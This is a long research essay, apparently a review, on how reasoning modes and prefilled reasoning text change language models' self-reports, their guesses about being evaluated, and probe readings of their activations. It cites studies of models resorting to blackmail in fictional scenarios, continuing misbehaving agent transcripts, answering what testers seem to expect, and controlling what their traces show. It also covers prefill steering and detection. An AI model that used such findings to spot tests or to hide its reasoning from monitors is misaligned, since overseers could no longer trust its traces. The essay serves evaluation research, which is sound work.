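Both models denied being conscious in both modes. On the plain questions, reasoning seemed to make the denials firmer. But it seems to have made GPT-OSS more decisive in general, not just more certain that it lacks experience. Its answers about humans also became more definite, and so did its answers to negated questions. A consistent model's answers to a question and its negation should add up to about 1, and for GPT-OSS the sum rose from 0.71 to 0.90 with reasoning on. GPT-OSS has no "off" setting, so the prefilled trace may also have been an unusual input, which could have made its answers vaguer.

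With reasoning on, the sum for Qwen3 fell from 0.88 to 0.73, and the model was more likely to answer "No" both when asked whether it was conscious and when asked whether it was not. The traces suggest that it sometimes mishandled the negation. Asked whether it was true that it was not aware of its own existence, it reasoned that it had no subjective experience, which should lead to "Yes", but then strongly favoured "No". A tester using only the plain questions would have reported a stronger denial and missed this confusion. The change on the plain questions is small, a little under two standard errors if the two modes are treated as separate samples.

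Traces can also show that a model misread the question. When Qwen3 was asked "Is it true that you can hear rhythm in music or speech?", it took "you" to mean the user, reasoned about human hearing and answered "Yes". With reasoning on, GPT-OSS gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.56 on questions about its own hearing, touch, smell and taste, but only 0.04 when the same questions were about language models. Llama 3.1 70B had a similar gap without reasoning (0.58 against 0.12). It may have misread the questions too, but there is no trace that could confirm this.

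Changing the prompt affected Qwen3's answers more than turning reasoning on or off did. When Kaiser and Enderby began by telling the model to focus on its own processing, its probability of answering "Yes" to the plain questions about itself rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The probability for the negated questions fell from 0.68 to the same 0.31, and the model became less sure that humans are conscious. This looks more like confusion than a new belief about itself.

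That prompt resembled those in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025). The researchers told seven models to "focus on any focus itself", let each write a continuation, and then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Over 50 trials per model, between 66% and 100% of answers described an experience. Without that instruction, six of the models never described one, while Claude 4 Opus always did.

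Berg and colleagues report the number of trials and a temperature of 0.5, but not the reasoning setting. The Claude API did not allow that temperature with reasoning on, so the Claude models must have run with reasoning off. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned by default at the time, so the comparison may have mixed modes. Even the models without a reasoning trace had written a passage about their own attention before they answered, so the result does not show what either mode would produce without that passage.

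*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) asked four models to rate their own distress from 1 to 7 while they worked on a task that was secretly impossible. The models could use a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and resetting them to neutral, but it did nothing. Although none of the 200 runs succeeded, the models' ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used this tool. The drop was much smaller after they used a neutral tool.

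Szeider gives no reasoning setting either. The temperature of 0 implies that Claude Opus 4.5 ran without reasoning, while reasoning could not be turned off in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. All three models' ratings fell by similar amounts (1.48, 1.52 and 1.38 points), so the effect probably does not depend on a reasoning trace. Finding out whether reasoning makes the effect larger or smaller would require testing the same model with and without it.

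Anthropic's system cards contain the largest published interviews of this kind. For Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic ran about 25 automated interviews on each of 41 questions about the model's situation. The model rated its situation 4.66 on a scale where 4 is neutral and put the chance that it deserves moral consideration at 41%, compared with 24% for Claude Mythos 5. It said in 96.9% of responses that its own reports were unreliable. The card does not compare modes or give the reasoning setting for these interviews, though it does give the setting for some other tests, including one of covert sabotage. The September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 summarises its interviews in similar terms and describes the model's self-rated sentiment as in line with other recent models.

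Anthropic checked the stability of Opus 5's answers in other ways. Interviewers who pushed it towards positive or negative answers moved its rating by only 0.58 points, but that doesn't show that its answers would be the same in the other reasoning mode. Opus 5 accepts requests with reasoning disabled, so Anthropic or an outside group could repeat the interviews in both modes. For now, the 41% comes from one unstated configuration, and part of its difference from another model's figure could come from how much each model reasoned.

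### Whether the model says it is in a test

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared "thinking" and "instruct" versions of three models on 240 requests, half written in the style of an AI researcher and half in the style of an ordinary user. The system prompt said the model was helping a real user. The researchers then asked whether the request came from a real person with a problem or was an evaluation.

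The thinking versions answered "evaluation" more often in all three pairs, by 9.3 to 30.8 points:

| Model | Version | All requests | Researcher style | Ordinary style | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | Instruct | 11.7% | 18.3% | 5.0% | 0.74 |
| | Thinking | 42.5% | 57.5% | 27.5% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-235B | Instruct | 39.6% | 59.2% | 20.0% | 1.07 |
| | Thinking | 48.9% | 63.6% | 34.5% | 0.75 |
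| Kimi-K2 | Instruct | 50.0% | 78.3% | 21.7% | 1.57 |
| | Thinking | 78.2% | 95.8% | 60.5% | 1.46 |

Baek and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more likely to infer that someone is monitoring them. However, they compared pairs of separately trained checkpoints, so the difference within each pair is not the effect of turning reasoning on.

It is also doubtful that the thinking versions were better at recognising tests, because they answered "evaluation" more often for ordinary requests too. The last column, calculated from the published rates, measures how well each version separated the two styles, with 0 meaning not at all. It accounts for rates near 100% having little room to rise. On this measure, the thinking version did about as well as the instruct version in one pair and worse in the other two. This resembles the probe in the opening section whose scores all rose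 without changing order.

The explanations fit this account. For a request about organising a warehouse, the 80B instruct version treated the technical detail as a sign of a real problem. The thinking version described the same request as "overly structured and generic" and classified it as a test. GPT-5 wrote all the text for the experiment, so in a sense both styles were tests, and a model that classified every request as a test would have been right.

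Asking a model directly whether it is being evaluated may also suggest the idea to it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) used a judge to check reasoning traces for signs that the model was treating the task as an evaluation. For 11 of 15 models, the judge found such signs in fewer than 5% of traces in every condition. The models and tasks differed from those of Baek and colleagues, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable, but a model can evidently answer "evaluation" when asked and still rarely mention it unprompted.

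Spontaneous remarks are a poor measure for comparing modes, because a model with reasoning off has no trace to make them in. They may also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more than earlier models. But its card for Mythos 5.1 describes that model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what its trace contains, so silence in a trace is weak evidence that the model noticed nothing.

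A better comparison would use one hybrid model and a signal that both modes can produce. Elsewhere in their study, Baek and colleagues used type hints, optional labels in Python code, as such a signal. They told models to add the hints only if they suspected an evaluation, and then checked the code. Running that test on the same weights with reasoning on and off would separate the effect of the switch from the effect of training.

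### Better self-knowledge or a more expected answer

Reasoning could change a self-description by letting the model draw on more of what it knows about itself. Ackerman's game supports this, since several models noticed their own ignorance only when they could reason. Reasoning could also let the model work out what the tester wants to hear. For example, Kaiser and Enderby's study includes a GPT-OSS trace in which the model was asked whether it could imagine an object from another angle. It considered that it might not have real visual imagination, guessed that "they'd expect Yes", and said yes.

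Szeider's results show that a hint about the expected answer can change a model's self-report even when the task stays the same. The reports may still have been accurate because, as Szeider points out, the tool's description might have changed the model's internal state, much as a placebo can change how much pain a patient feels. Baek and colleagues found that training models to be more sycophantic made three of four significantly better at telling researchers' requests from ordinary ones, which suggests a link between sycophancy and noticing who is asking. Neither experiment varied the reasoning mode.

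To separate the two explanations, a tester needs a self-description that can be checked against behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about specific intentions and then measured what the models did. When both took place in the same conversation, stated intentions about giving in to social pressure predicted behaviour fairly well, with a correlation of 0.47. In separate conversations, that correlation fell sharply, while the one for honesty remained. Models tended to act on whatever they had just said, so the self-report and the behaviour test need separate conversations.

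In a hypothetical example, a model abandons a correct answer 40% of the time when a user objects, whether reasoning is on or off. When the tester asks in a new conversation how often it does this, its estimate is 10% with reasoning off and 35% with reasoning on. The second estimate is closer, but the model might have given it only because the tester seemed to want a confession. To check this, the tester asks again in both modes, once with a prompt implying that good models stand firm and once with a prompt implying that honest models admit to giving in.

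If the model's estimate with reasoning on stays near 35% under both prompts, and the same happens for other behaviours with different true rates, reasoning is probably helping the model describe itself. If the estimate moves to 10% under one prompt and 60% under the other, and moves less with reasoning off, reasoning is helping the model find the expected answer. Both effects could occur in the same model. The tester also has to measure the behaviour in each mode, because a model that gives in less often when it reasons would have to give a different estimate for each mode to be accurate.

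The same approach would work for Madur's labels. A tester could collect a model's label in each mode and then, in new conversations, present dilemmas where utilitarian and deontological reasoning lead to different verdicts. If the labels given with reasoning on predicted those verdicts better, that would be evidence of better self-knowledge. For questions about sentience, a tester can find out whether hints move the answers more with reasoning on, but no behaviour would show which answer is true.

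## Prefilling reasoning text

Comparing a model's answers with reasoning on and off can show that reasoning changes an answer, but not whether the words in the trace caused the change. In Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas, some answers changed after the model was told to deliberate but before it had written any reasoning. To test the effect of the words themselves, evaluators can write or edit part of the trace and let the model continue from there.

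Testers can use such a prefill to find out whether the trace r causes the answer y. They keep the prompt x the same, change r and check whether P(y | x, r) changes. They can also use a prefill to see how a model continues from a state it would rarely reach alone. If an agent starts to sabotage its task in one run out of 100,000, waiting for examples to study is impractical, so a tester can write the first steps of the sabotage into the agent's earlier turns and see whether the agent continues.

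A test of whether reasoning affects the answer works best with text the model could plausibly have written, because strange text may change the answer through its strangeness alone. A test of a rare state has to use unlikely text, so the tester also needs to know whether the model is reacting to the situation or to signs that someone else wrote the text.

### Choices that affect the result

| Choice | Options | Why it matters |
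|---|---|---|
| Where to insert text | Start or middle of the trace, start of the answer, an earlier turn | The model may already have settled on an answer |
| How much to insert | One sentence, part of a trace, a whole trace | A longer insert can supply facts and arguments as well as a conclusion |
| Whose text to use | The tester's, another model's, the same model's from another context, or a fresh sample at that point | Text that fits badly is easier to ignore or reject |
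| What the model does next | Continue reasoning, or answer at once | A model that continues can correct the insert |

The last choice determines which quantity the test measures. Write r* for the trace up to the end of the inserted text. A forced answer measures P(y | x, r*). If the model may continue, the test measures

Σ_c P(c | x, r*) · P(y | x, r*, c),

where c is the rest of the trace.

Suppose a sentence inserted into a model's reasoning recommends option B. The model picks B 90% of the time when it must answer immediately, but only 20% of the time when it can continue reasoning first. In the other 80% of continuations, it rejects the suggestion and picks A.

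### Inserting a sentence

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of inserting sentences into models' reasoning in two fictional scenarios where reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, mentioned consequences or other options, or told the model to pause or question its plan. After each insertion, the model continued reasoning.

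The researchers compared sentences from four sources: sentences they wrote by hand, sentences from other models' traces, sentences from the same model's traces in other runs, and on-policy sentences. To get the on-policy sentences, they sampled a batch of possible next sentences from the model at the chosen point and kept those closest in meaning to the target.

Sentences from the first three sources barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, at best cutting the behaviour by 100% for some targets. Sentences from the same model's other runs did little, which suggests that text had to fit what came before it as well as match the model's style.

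The hand-written sentences did change what the models wrote next. In the blackmail scenario, the plan shifted within the surrounding 128 characters in 64.7% of cases after a hand-written sentence and in 67.4% after a resampled one. The two kinds of sentence differed far more in their effect on final outcomes, so the models probably often responded to the hand-written sentence and then returned to their earlier plan.

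Authorship may not explain the whole difference. A hand-written sentence and a resampled one with identical wording would have identical effects, so the resampled sentences must have differed in content. Some may have contained the start of a new plan as well as a doubt, and a filter based on similar meaning would not necessarily exclude them.

Deleting a sentence is also harder than it looks, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until neither the sentence S nor anything similar appeared in the rest of the trace, and then measured

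importance of S = D_KL[outcomes without S ‖ outcomes with S].

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four resamples and had a D_KL of about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, 0.003 corresponds to a shift of three or four percentage points. Removing these sentences hardly changed the outcome, although a reader of the traces might have concluded that self-preservation drove the blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

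### Moving a trace to another prompt

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues found that inserted reasoning can override the prompt. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, choosing left, right, up or down at each step.

The researchers took the prompt from one decision, A, and added the first 10%, 50% or 90% (approximately) of the reasoning from another decision, B, which had led to a different move. They then forced the model to answer. Across 396 mismatched pairs, the average probability of B's move was between 0.60 and 0.67, depending on how much of B's reasoning they included. The probability of A's move was only 0.13 to 0.17.

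They also ran 396 control pairs in which the prompt and the reasoning matched. At the 90% cut, the most likely move agreed with the reasoning in 98.5% of matched pairs and 68.9% of mismatched pairs. The prompt therefore still had some influence, but less than the inserted reasoning.

The grid's layout was fixed, so two prompts could differ only in the agent's position and in whether it had the key or had opened the door. A trace from decision B would often describe the wrong position, and the model may have chosen a sensible move for that position instead of the one in the prompt. The trace still affected the answer, but the effect could have come from either the false position or the trace's argument.

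The result at the 10% cut is harder to explain. In a separate analysis of intact traces, the model's eventual move had an average probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning, yet a similar amount of text had a stronger effect under the wrong prompt. The pairs may have come from decisions that the model settled unusually early. In the intact traces, the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. The next section covers how early a model settles on a refusal.

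Macar and colleagues also moved reasoning between prompts, but let the model continue it. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For 40 questions where the hint worked, they chose a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by progressively longer openings of the trace, adding one sentence at a time, and sampled 100 continuations of each opening.

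Transplanting more of the trace made the hinted answer more common, and the increase was usually gradual rather than concentrated at a single sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small steps, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with the hint.

### Why the effects differ so much

Adding a single sentence to a trace can also change the answer, as another test by Okcu and colleagues showed. They wrote a sentence saying that the model should double-check and that a different move was correct. The forced answer switched to the suggested move every time when the model's eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

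| Experiment | Inserted text | Next step | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macar, sentences | A doubt, an ethical concern or similar, from outside that trace | Model continues | Near zero |
| Macar, transplants | A growing part of a trace written with a hint | Model continues | Hinted answer gradually becomes more common |
| Okcu, sentences | A sentence naming a different move | Forced answer | Answer switches in 62.5–100% of cases |
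| Okcu, transplants | 10–90% of another decision's trace | Forced answer | The trace's move gets a probability of 0.60–0.67 |

Forcing the answer probably explains much of the difference between the sentence tests, because it leaves the model no room to reject the suggestion. The sentence's content also matters, since "The correct move is left" gives the model an answer to copy, while a sentence expressing doubt about blackmail leaves it to find an alternative. Longer transplants can also sway the model even when it has a chance to correct them, because each biased step makes the next one look reasonable.

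The studies also used different models and tasks, and nobody has varied these factors separately. A tester could insert the same sentences into the same traces, then force an answer in one copy of each trace and let the model keep reasoning in another. If a sentence changes most forced answers but few final ones, the model can recover from it. Reporting only the forced answers would exaggerate how much that sentence matters in ordinary use.

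### Whether the model notices the insertion

A prefill test is harder to interpret if the model can tell that someone else wrote part of its turn. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, June 2026) measures detection (whether a model says that its text was inserted) separately from resistance (whether its final answer goes against the inserted text).

The researchers used trivial choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, because a model might reject harmful text on principle without recognising that someone had inserted it. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 such questions. The researchers removed duplicates, leaving 1,527, and GPT-5 rephrased each of these seven ways. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions where it made the same choice all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 such stable preferences. The main comparison covered eight models.

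The text went into one of three places:

- **The reasoning.** The insert was a few sentences of reasoning that stopped mid-sentence.
- **The answer.** The insert was an opening of about 25 words, again stopping mid-sentence.
- **An earlier turn.** The insert was a complete reply, after which the user asked for one final answer.

In the main tests, each model wrote its own inserts after being told to argue for a given option. Half argued for the option the model normally chose and half for the other. After the model finished, the researchers asked it whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately. GPT-5 judged resistance from the final answer.

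For reasoning inserts that argued against its preference, Opus 4.5 reached 67.6% balanced accuracy at detection and resisted 48.6% of the time. It never wrongly flagged its own untouched text. Balanced accuracy averages the results for the two kinds of text, so

67.6% = (share flagged + 100%) / 2,

which means that it flagged only about 35% of the inserts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of reasoning inserts, although each model had a different set of questions, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

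The published figures for Opus 4.5 imply roughly this split:

| | Resisted the insert | Followed the insert |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged it | 24% | 11% |
| Did not flag it | 25% | 40% |

In about half of the cases where a model resisted the inserted text, it did not flag the text. A tester who looked only for statements such as "I didn't write that" would have missed these cases. Models also sometimes flagged the text but went along with it, especially when it was inserted in the answer. Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of cases with inserts in the answer.

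In this table, Opus 4.5 resisted 69% of the inserts it flagged and 38% of those it didn't. Detecting an insert may have led the model to resist it, but the detection question came last, so resisting could also have helped the model detect the insert. For example, when the reasoning argued for blockbuster games and the model then chose indie games, the contradiction was a clue that text had been inserted. In one explanation, the model cited a similar mismatch between reasoning that favoured saltwater and an answer of "Freshwater".

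Detection and resistance also depended on different features of the text. When another model rephrased the inserts without changing their arguments, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold for Opus 4.5, but resistance hardly changed. Inserts that argued against the model's preference raised the odds of resistance by a factor of 32 and the odds of detection by a factor of only 1.7. Resistance may therefore often be just the model returning to a strong preference.

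A test with more serious questions, about ethics and AI alignment, supports this. Opus 4.5's resistance to reasoning inserts rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to guessing. When it objected, it blamed the question or called the inserted text its own mistake, and it almost never said the text wasn't its own.

### What the detection scores depend on

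The researchers tested Opus 4.5, like other closed models that don't accept a prefilled reasoning trace, with a visible imitation of one. With reasoning off, they opened a thinking tag in the ordinary response and wrote the insert after it. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged a reasoning insert, it cited the unusual structure 97% of the time, mainly the visible tag. Its result on reasoning inserts therefore doesn't show how well it would detect changes to its native trace.

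The tag can't be the only clue, though. In another test, the researchers gave the model writing the inserts five examples of the target model's ordinary responses to imitate. The tag was still there, but Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning inserts, from 35% to 0% for answers and from 9% to 0% for earlier turns. Explanations that cite the tag may therefore not give the real cause of detection.

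Test software can also add clues that a model did not write the earlier messages in a conversation. When the researchers reloaded saved conversations by GPT-5.2, the Inspect evaluation software sometimes added a tag with an encoded message identifier to the end of the model's turn. The tag appeared in the raw API request but not in the software's transcript viewer. Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chat transcripts was 34% with the tags and 10% after the researchers removed them. In some explanations, Opus 4.5 cited the tag as evidence that it had not written the messages.

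The wording of the detection question matters as well. In a separate comparison on opposing reasoning inserts, letting Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its balanced accuracy from 72% to 96%. On records of software tasks, it fell from 80% with the original question to 52% with one that invited reasoning. Those two questions also differed in wording, so reasoning may not have caused the drop. A detection score should be reported with the exact question and whether the model could reason before answering it.

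Long agent transcripts contain further misleading clues. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a software task as their own work if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to remember "the whole thinking process" behind a solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite bias and denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful solutions. It would have looked very good at spotting other models' work if its own transcripts had not been included as a control.

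This problem directly affects tests of rare states. Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent was already misbehaving and checked whether they continued. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehavior in about 94% of cases, and Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, in about 58%. When asked about the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 said for 88% of the transcripts that it had not written them. A model that stops may be correcting what it takes to be its own mistake or refusing to continue someone else's. The researchers could not measure how often Opus 4.5 would deny writing messages it had in fact written, because they had no examples of it misbehaving in this way on its own.

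Models rarely mention a prefill unless asked. In a more controlled test of 14 models, some could distinguish original from replaced turns when asked, and Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. When the researchers only asked the models to continue, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever mentioned the replacement, and they seldom did. A model's failure to mention a prefill is therefore weak evidence that it didn't detect the prefill.

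### Signs of recognition inside the model

Even a model that says nothing can process inserted text differently. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of each next-token prediction,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Low entropy means that the model strongly favours a few tokens. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and the researchers then ran each model over all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own text.

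At around 70 billion parameters, the gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (natural-log units). A gap of 0.4 nats means about 1.5 times as many effective choices for the next token. There was almost no gap at 2 billion parameters or in a Llama model before its chat training.

A prefill can also raise entropy by replacing the subject the model was going to write about. A chat model asked to think of a food tends to settle on one before it writes the first word. The researchers prefilled "Haggis is" after that request and after a request to describe haggis, and entropy in the rest of the answer was higher in the first case. The same happened in all eight subject areas. Continuations from an unexpected prefill may therefore vary more, and a tester may need more samples to measure them equally well.

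The researchers also asked Llama-3.1-70B whether the start of its answer had been prefilled. When they replaced its stored activations for the user's request with those from a request for the prefilled topic, the model became much less likely to report a prefill in all five areas tested. The reverse change could make it report a prefill when there was none. The part of the activations that tracked surprise did not produce these effects, so the model's explicit reports seem to depend on a different mechanism from the changes in entropy.

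*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found something similar in Claude. The tester gave Claude a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When the tester asked in the next turn whether Claude had meant to say that word, it usually answered that it was an accident.

Lindsey then added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model processed the sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for using it. Adding the pattern for a random word did not have the same effect across the 50 sentence-word pairs, nor did adding the prefilled word's pattern after the prefill. Whether the model accepts the word seems to depend on what its earlier activations made likely, and not just on the text.

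Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable. Neither study tested native reasoning traces, and they share an author, so they are not fully independent. But they suggest that resampled text works better in a prefill because it follows from the model's state at that point, while a hand-written sentence can conflict with that state even if its style is perfect. Both studies also show that a model's claim that it meant to write something doesn't prove the model wrote it.

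### A procedure with controls

On a model that accepts prefills, a tester can start with questions where repeated runs nearly always give the same answer, then compare several conditions. In this invented example, the model normally chooses A:

| Condition | Chooses B |
|---|---|
| No prefill | 10% |
| The model's own traces, cut and reinserted | 11% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 12% |
| New text arguing for A (same direction) | 9% |
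| New text arguing for B (opposite direction) | 35% |
| Resampled text arguing for B | 60% |

A tester can check the prefilling software by reinserting the model's own reasoning. The tester samples many traces, because a single trace can lean towards one answer, then cuts each one at the chosen point and lets the model continue. The average result should match the runs with no prefill, apart from sampling error. A larger difference suggests a problem such as a missing space at the join, a hidden tag or a changed sampling setting. Reading the raw request also helps, since a transcript viewer may hide the fault.

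The same-direction and neutral conditions show how much unfamiliar text affects the result when it doesn't argue for B. Here they barely change it, so the rise to 35% comes mainly from the argument for B. If text arguing for A had also pushed the model towards B, the tester would have reason to suspect that the insert was confusing the model. Same-direction text also helps with the detection question, because it is inserted but doesn't contradict the model's preference.

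For the resampled condition, the tester generates many possible next sentences at the cut and keeps those that argue for B. Recording the number discarded shows how often the model argues for B at that point. If 10 of 500 samples qualify, the rate is about 2%. Such sentences raise the chance of choosing B by 50 percentage points, but because they are rare, they add only about one point to the model's ordinary rate of choosing B (0.02 × 50). If no sample qualifies, the test has no on-policy version, and the result describes a state the model may almost never reach.

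Evaluators should run each condition once with a forced answer and once with the model free to continue. In the free runs, a judge can also check whether the model accepted, ignored or argued against the inserted text.

The tester should ask the detection question after the final answer, in a copy of the conversation so that it can't affect later turns. The tester should ask it in every condition, including the untouched runs, and report the share flagged separately from the false-positive rate. Asking again in a copy that stops right after the insert would show whether the model recognised the insert itself or only noticed that its final answer contradicted the insert. Warning the model in advance is a different test. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5, its detection of opposing inserts rose by 24 to 28 points and its resistance by 17 to 45 points.

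If detection is common, the tester can try inserts that imitate the model's ordinary responses more closely. Dropping the flagged runs would make the model look easier to steer than it is, because the model resists more in those runs.

### Prefill scores in system cards

Developers mostly report prefills as a form of misuse. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 groups prefill susceptibility with jailbreaks, and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives prefills their own heading in its discussion of risks. The June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, although the absolute rate remained low.

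That card also describes an automated audit with about 2,900 sessions per model. An investigator model tests the target in simulated scenarios, and a judge model scores the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. The investigator can prefill the target's turns, change its thinking and effort settings, and rewind the conversation. Scores from such an audit can therefore combine results from different reasoning settings and kinds of prefilled text. Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models, because their absolute values depend on which scenarios the audit includes.

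A low susceptibility score doesn't show why a model resisted the inserted text. The model may have objected to the content, returned to a strong preference, or recognised that it hadn't written the text. Only the last kind of resistance would be likely to disappear if the insert read more like the model's own reasoning. Outside testers can't investigate this for Sonnet 5 or Sonnet 4.6 because the public API rejects prefills for both.

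## Reading probes with reasoning on and off

A model may resist a prefill without saying that it noticed one, so researchers also use probes to look for signs of recognition in its activations. They look for deception, evaluation awareness or an upcoming refusal in the same way. Turning reasoning on changes the text that produces the activations, so a probe's score can change between modes even if the model is equally deceptive in both.

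### Why the same probe gives a different score

If a deception probe gives a model's answers an average score of −1 with reasoning off and +1 with it on, the chat template may be causing the difference. Many probes read the last token before the model starts to write. In Qwen3, that token belongs to the header of the model's turn when reasoning is on, and to the end of the empty reasoning trace when it is off. *Entertain, then Cancel* keeps its templates identical apart from the empty trace, but still doesn't treat turning reasoning on or off as changing only the amount of reasoning. For claims about longer reasoning, it relies on tests that vary only the number of thinking tokens.

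Turning reasoning on also moves the answer later in the text. A word that comes 20 tokens after the question with reasoning off may come 3,000 tokens after it with reasoning on, and a probe trained on early tokens may not work on late ones.

The trace also becomes context for the answer. If the model considers lying and rejects the idea, a deception probe applied to the honest answer that follows may respond to the topic of lying. The off condition can also contain reasoning, since the off mode in hybrid models is often what *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes as a softened form of thinking.

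Finally, the higher score may be correct, because a model may be more deceptive with reasoning on. In Ackerman's game, for example, some models worked out in their traces that a lie would win a point.

Which of these explanations are possible depends on the token the probe reads. For a single question to Qwen3, the differences are:

| Token | Difference between the modes |
|---|---|
| Last token of the question | None |
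| Last token before the model writes | End of the turn's header (on) or of the empty trace (off) |
| First token the model writes | Start of the trace (on) or of the answer (off) |
| First token of the answer | A full trace comes before it (on) or an empty one (off) |

The first row helps explain a result from Goel and colleagues, who trained a probe on Qwen3-4B in each mode to detect a planted arithmetic error. The AUROCs were all about 0.99 and differed by at most 0.004 between modes. But the model's accuracy on the corrupted problems fell from 27.9% with reasoning off to 1.2% with it on. Goel and colleagues conclude that the model still encodes the error while its output gets worse.

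But their probes read the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. When they averaged over the prompt's tokens, nearly all the activations should have been the same in both modes, so the AUROCs could not differ much. The result is almost no evidence about what the model represents during or after a trace.

### Predicting a refusal from the first token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026), Princeton researchers tested how early a probe can predict a refusal. They gave four open-weight reasoning models 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which only sounded harmful. They counted a final answer as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labeled it one. They trained the probe, a logistic regression, to predict that label from the final-layer activations at the first token of the reasoning trace.

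Within the separate sets of harmful and harmless prompts, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 and its balanced accuracy from 76% to 88%. A control that used only the text of the first token did little better than guessing. With both sets of prompts pooled, the AUROCs were:

| Model | Activations at the first token | Text of the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.949 | 0.500 |
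| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.939 | 0.601 |

Pooling harmful and harmless prompts tends to raise the AUROC because harmfulness itself helps predict refusal. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts and 20 of 100 harmless ones, and a probe detects only harmfulness. Within each set, the probe gives every prompt the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Across both sets, its AUROC is 0.80, because most refused prompts are harmful and most answered ones are not. The figures for the separate sets are therefore better evidence that the probe can predict the model's decision.

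Even those figures may partly reflect the prompts. The text control shows that the first word of the trace does not predict the outcome, but the prompt still might, and the activations at the first token can carry information about the whole prompt. For example, GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of prompts from one harmless dataset, 42.9% from another and 3.0% from a third. By my calculation, a classifier given only which of the three datasets a prompt came from would have an AUROC of about 0.67. A classifier trained on the words of the prompt would be a stronger control.

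The researchers also trained probes at 20 positions along the prompt. The probes worked poorly over most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end, before the model had written anything. One would expect this if the decision depends on the whole request, since earlier tokens contain no information about later ones.

### Why separation falls in the middle of a trace

To follow the signal through the trace, the researchers calculated a version of the Fisher discriminant ratio at 100 evenly spaced positions:

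J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / tr Σ_W(t)

Here μ_R(t) and μ_C(t) are the average activations at position t in traces that end in refusal and in compliance. The numerator is the squared distance between them, and the denominator is the total variance within the two groups. In all four models, J was high at the first token, fell through the body of the trace and rose again at the end. J followed the same pattern in five more models, including Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-9B.

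The valley could appear even if the model keeps track of its decision, because J also falls when activations vary more within each group. If a single activation has a mean of −1 in one group and +1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, J is 4/(1 + 1) = 2. If the standard deviations double and the means stay the same, J falls to 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5.

That kind of spread is likely midway through a trace, where the model may be quoting the request in one trace and listing chemicals in another. The first tokens vary much less. For Olmo, the text control scored exactly 0.500 with no measurable error, which suggests that every trace began with the same token.

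J also includes variance unrelated to refusal, which a trained probe could learn to ignore. Similarly, Boppana and colleagues say their single-token probes failed because no one token is likely to encode the answer consistently throughout a long trace. A weak reading mid-trace can therefore come from a limitation of the probe.

### Does the trace change the outcome?

The Princeton researchers tested this more directly by cutting traces short. For each prompt, they sampled eight traces, cut each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of the eight answers that refuse, their measure is

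4q(1 − q),

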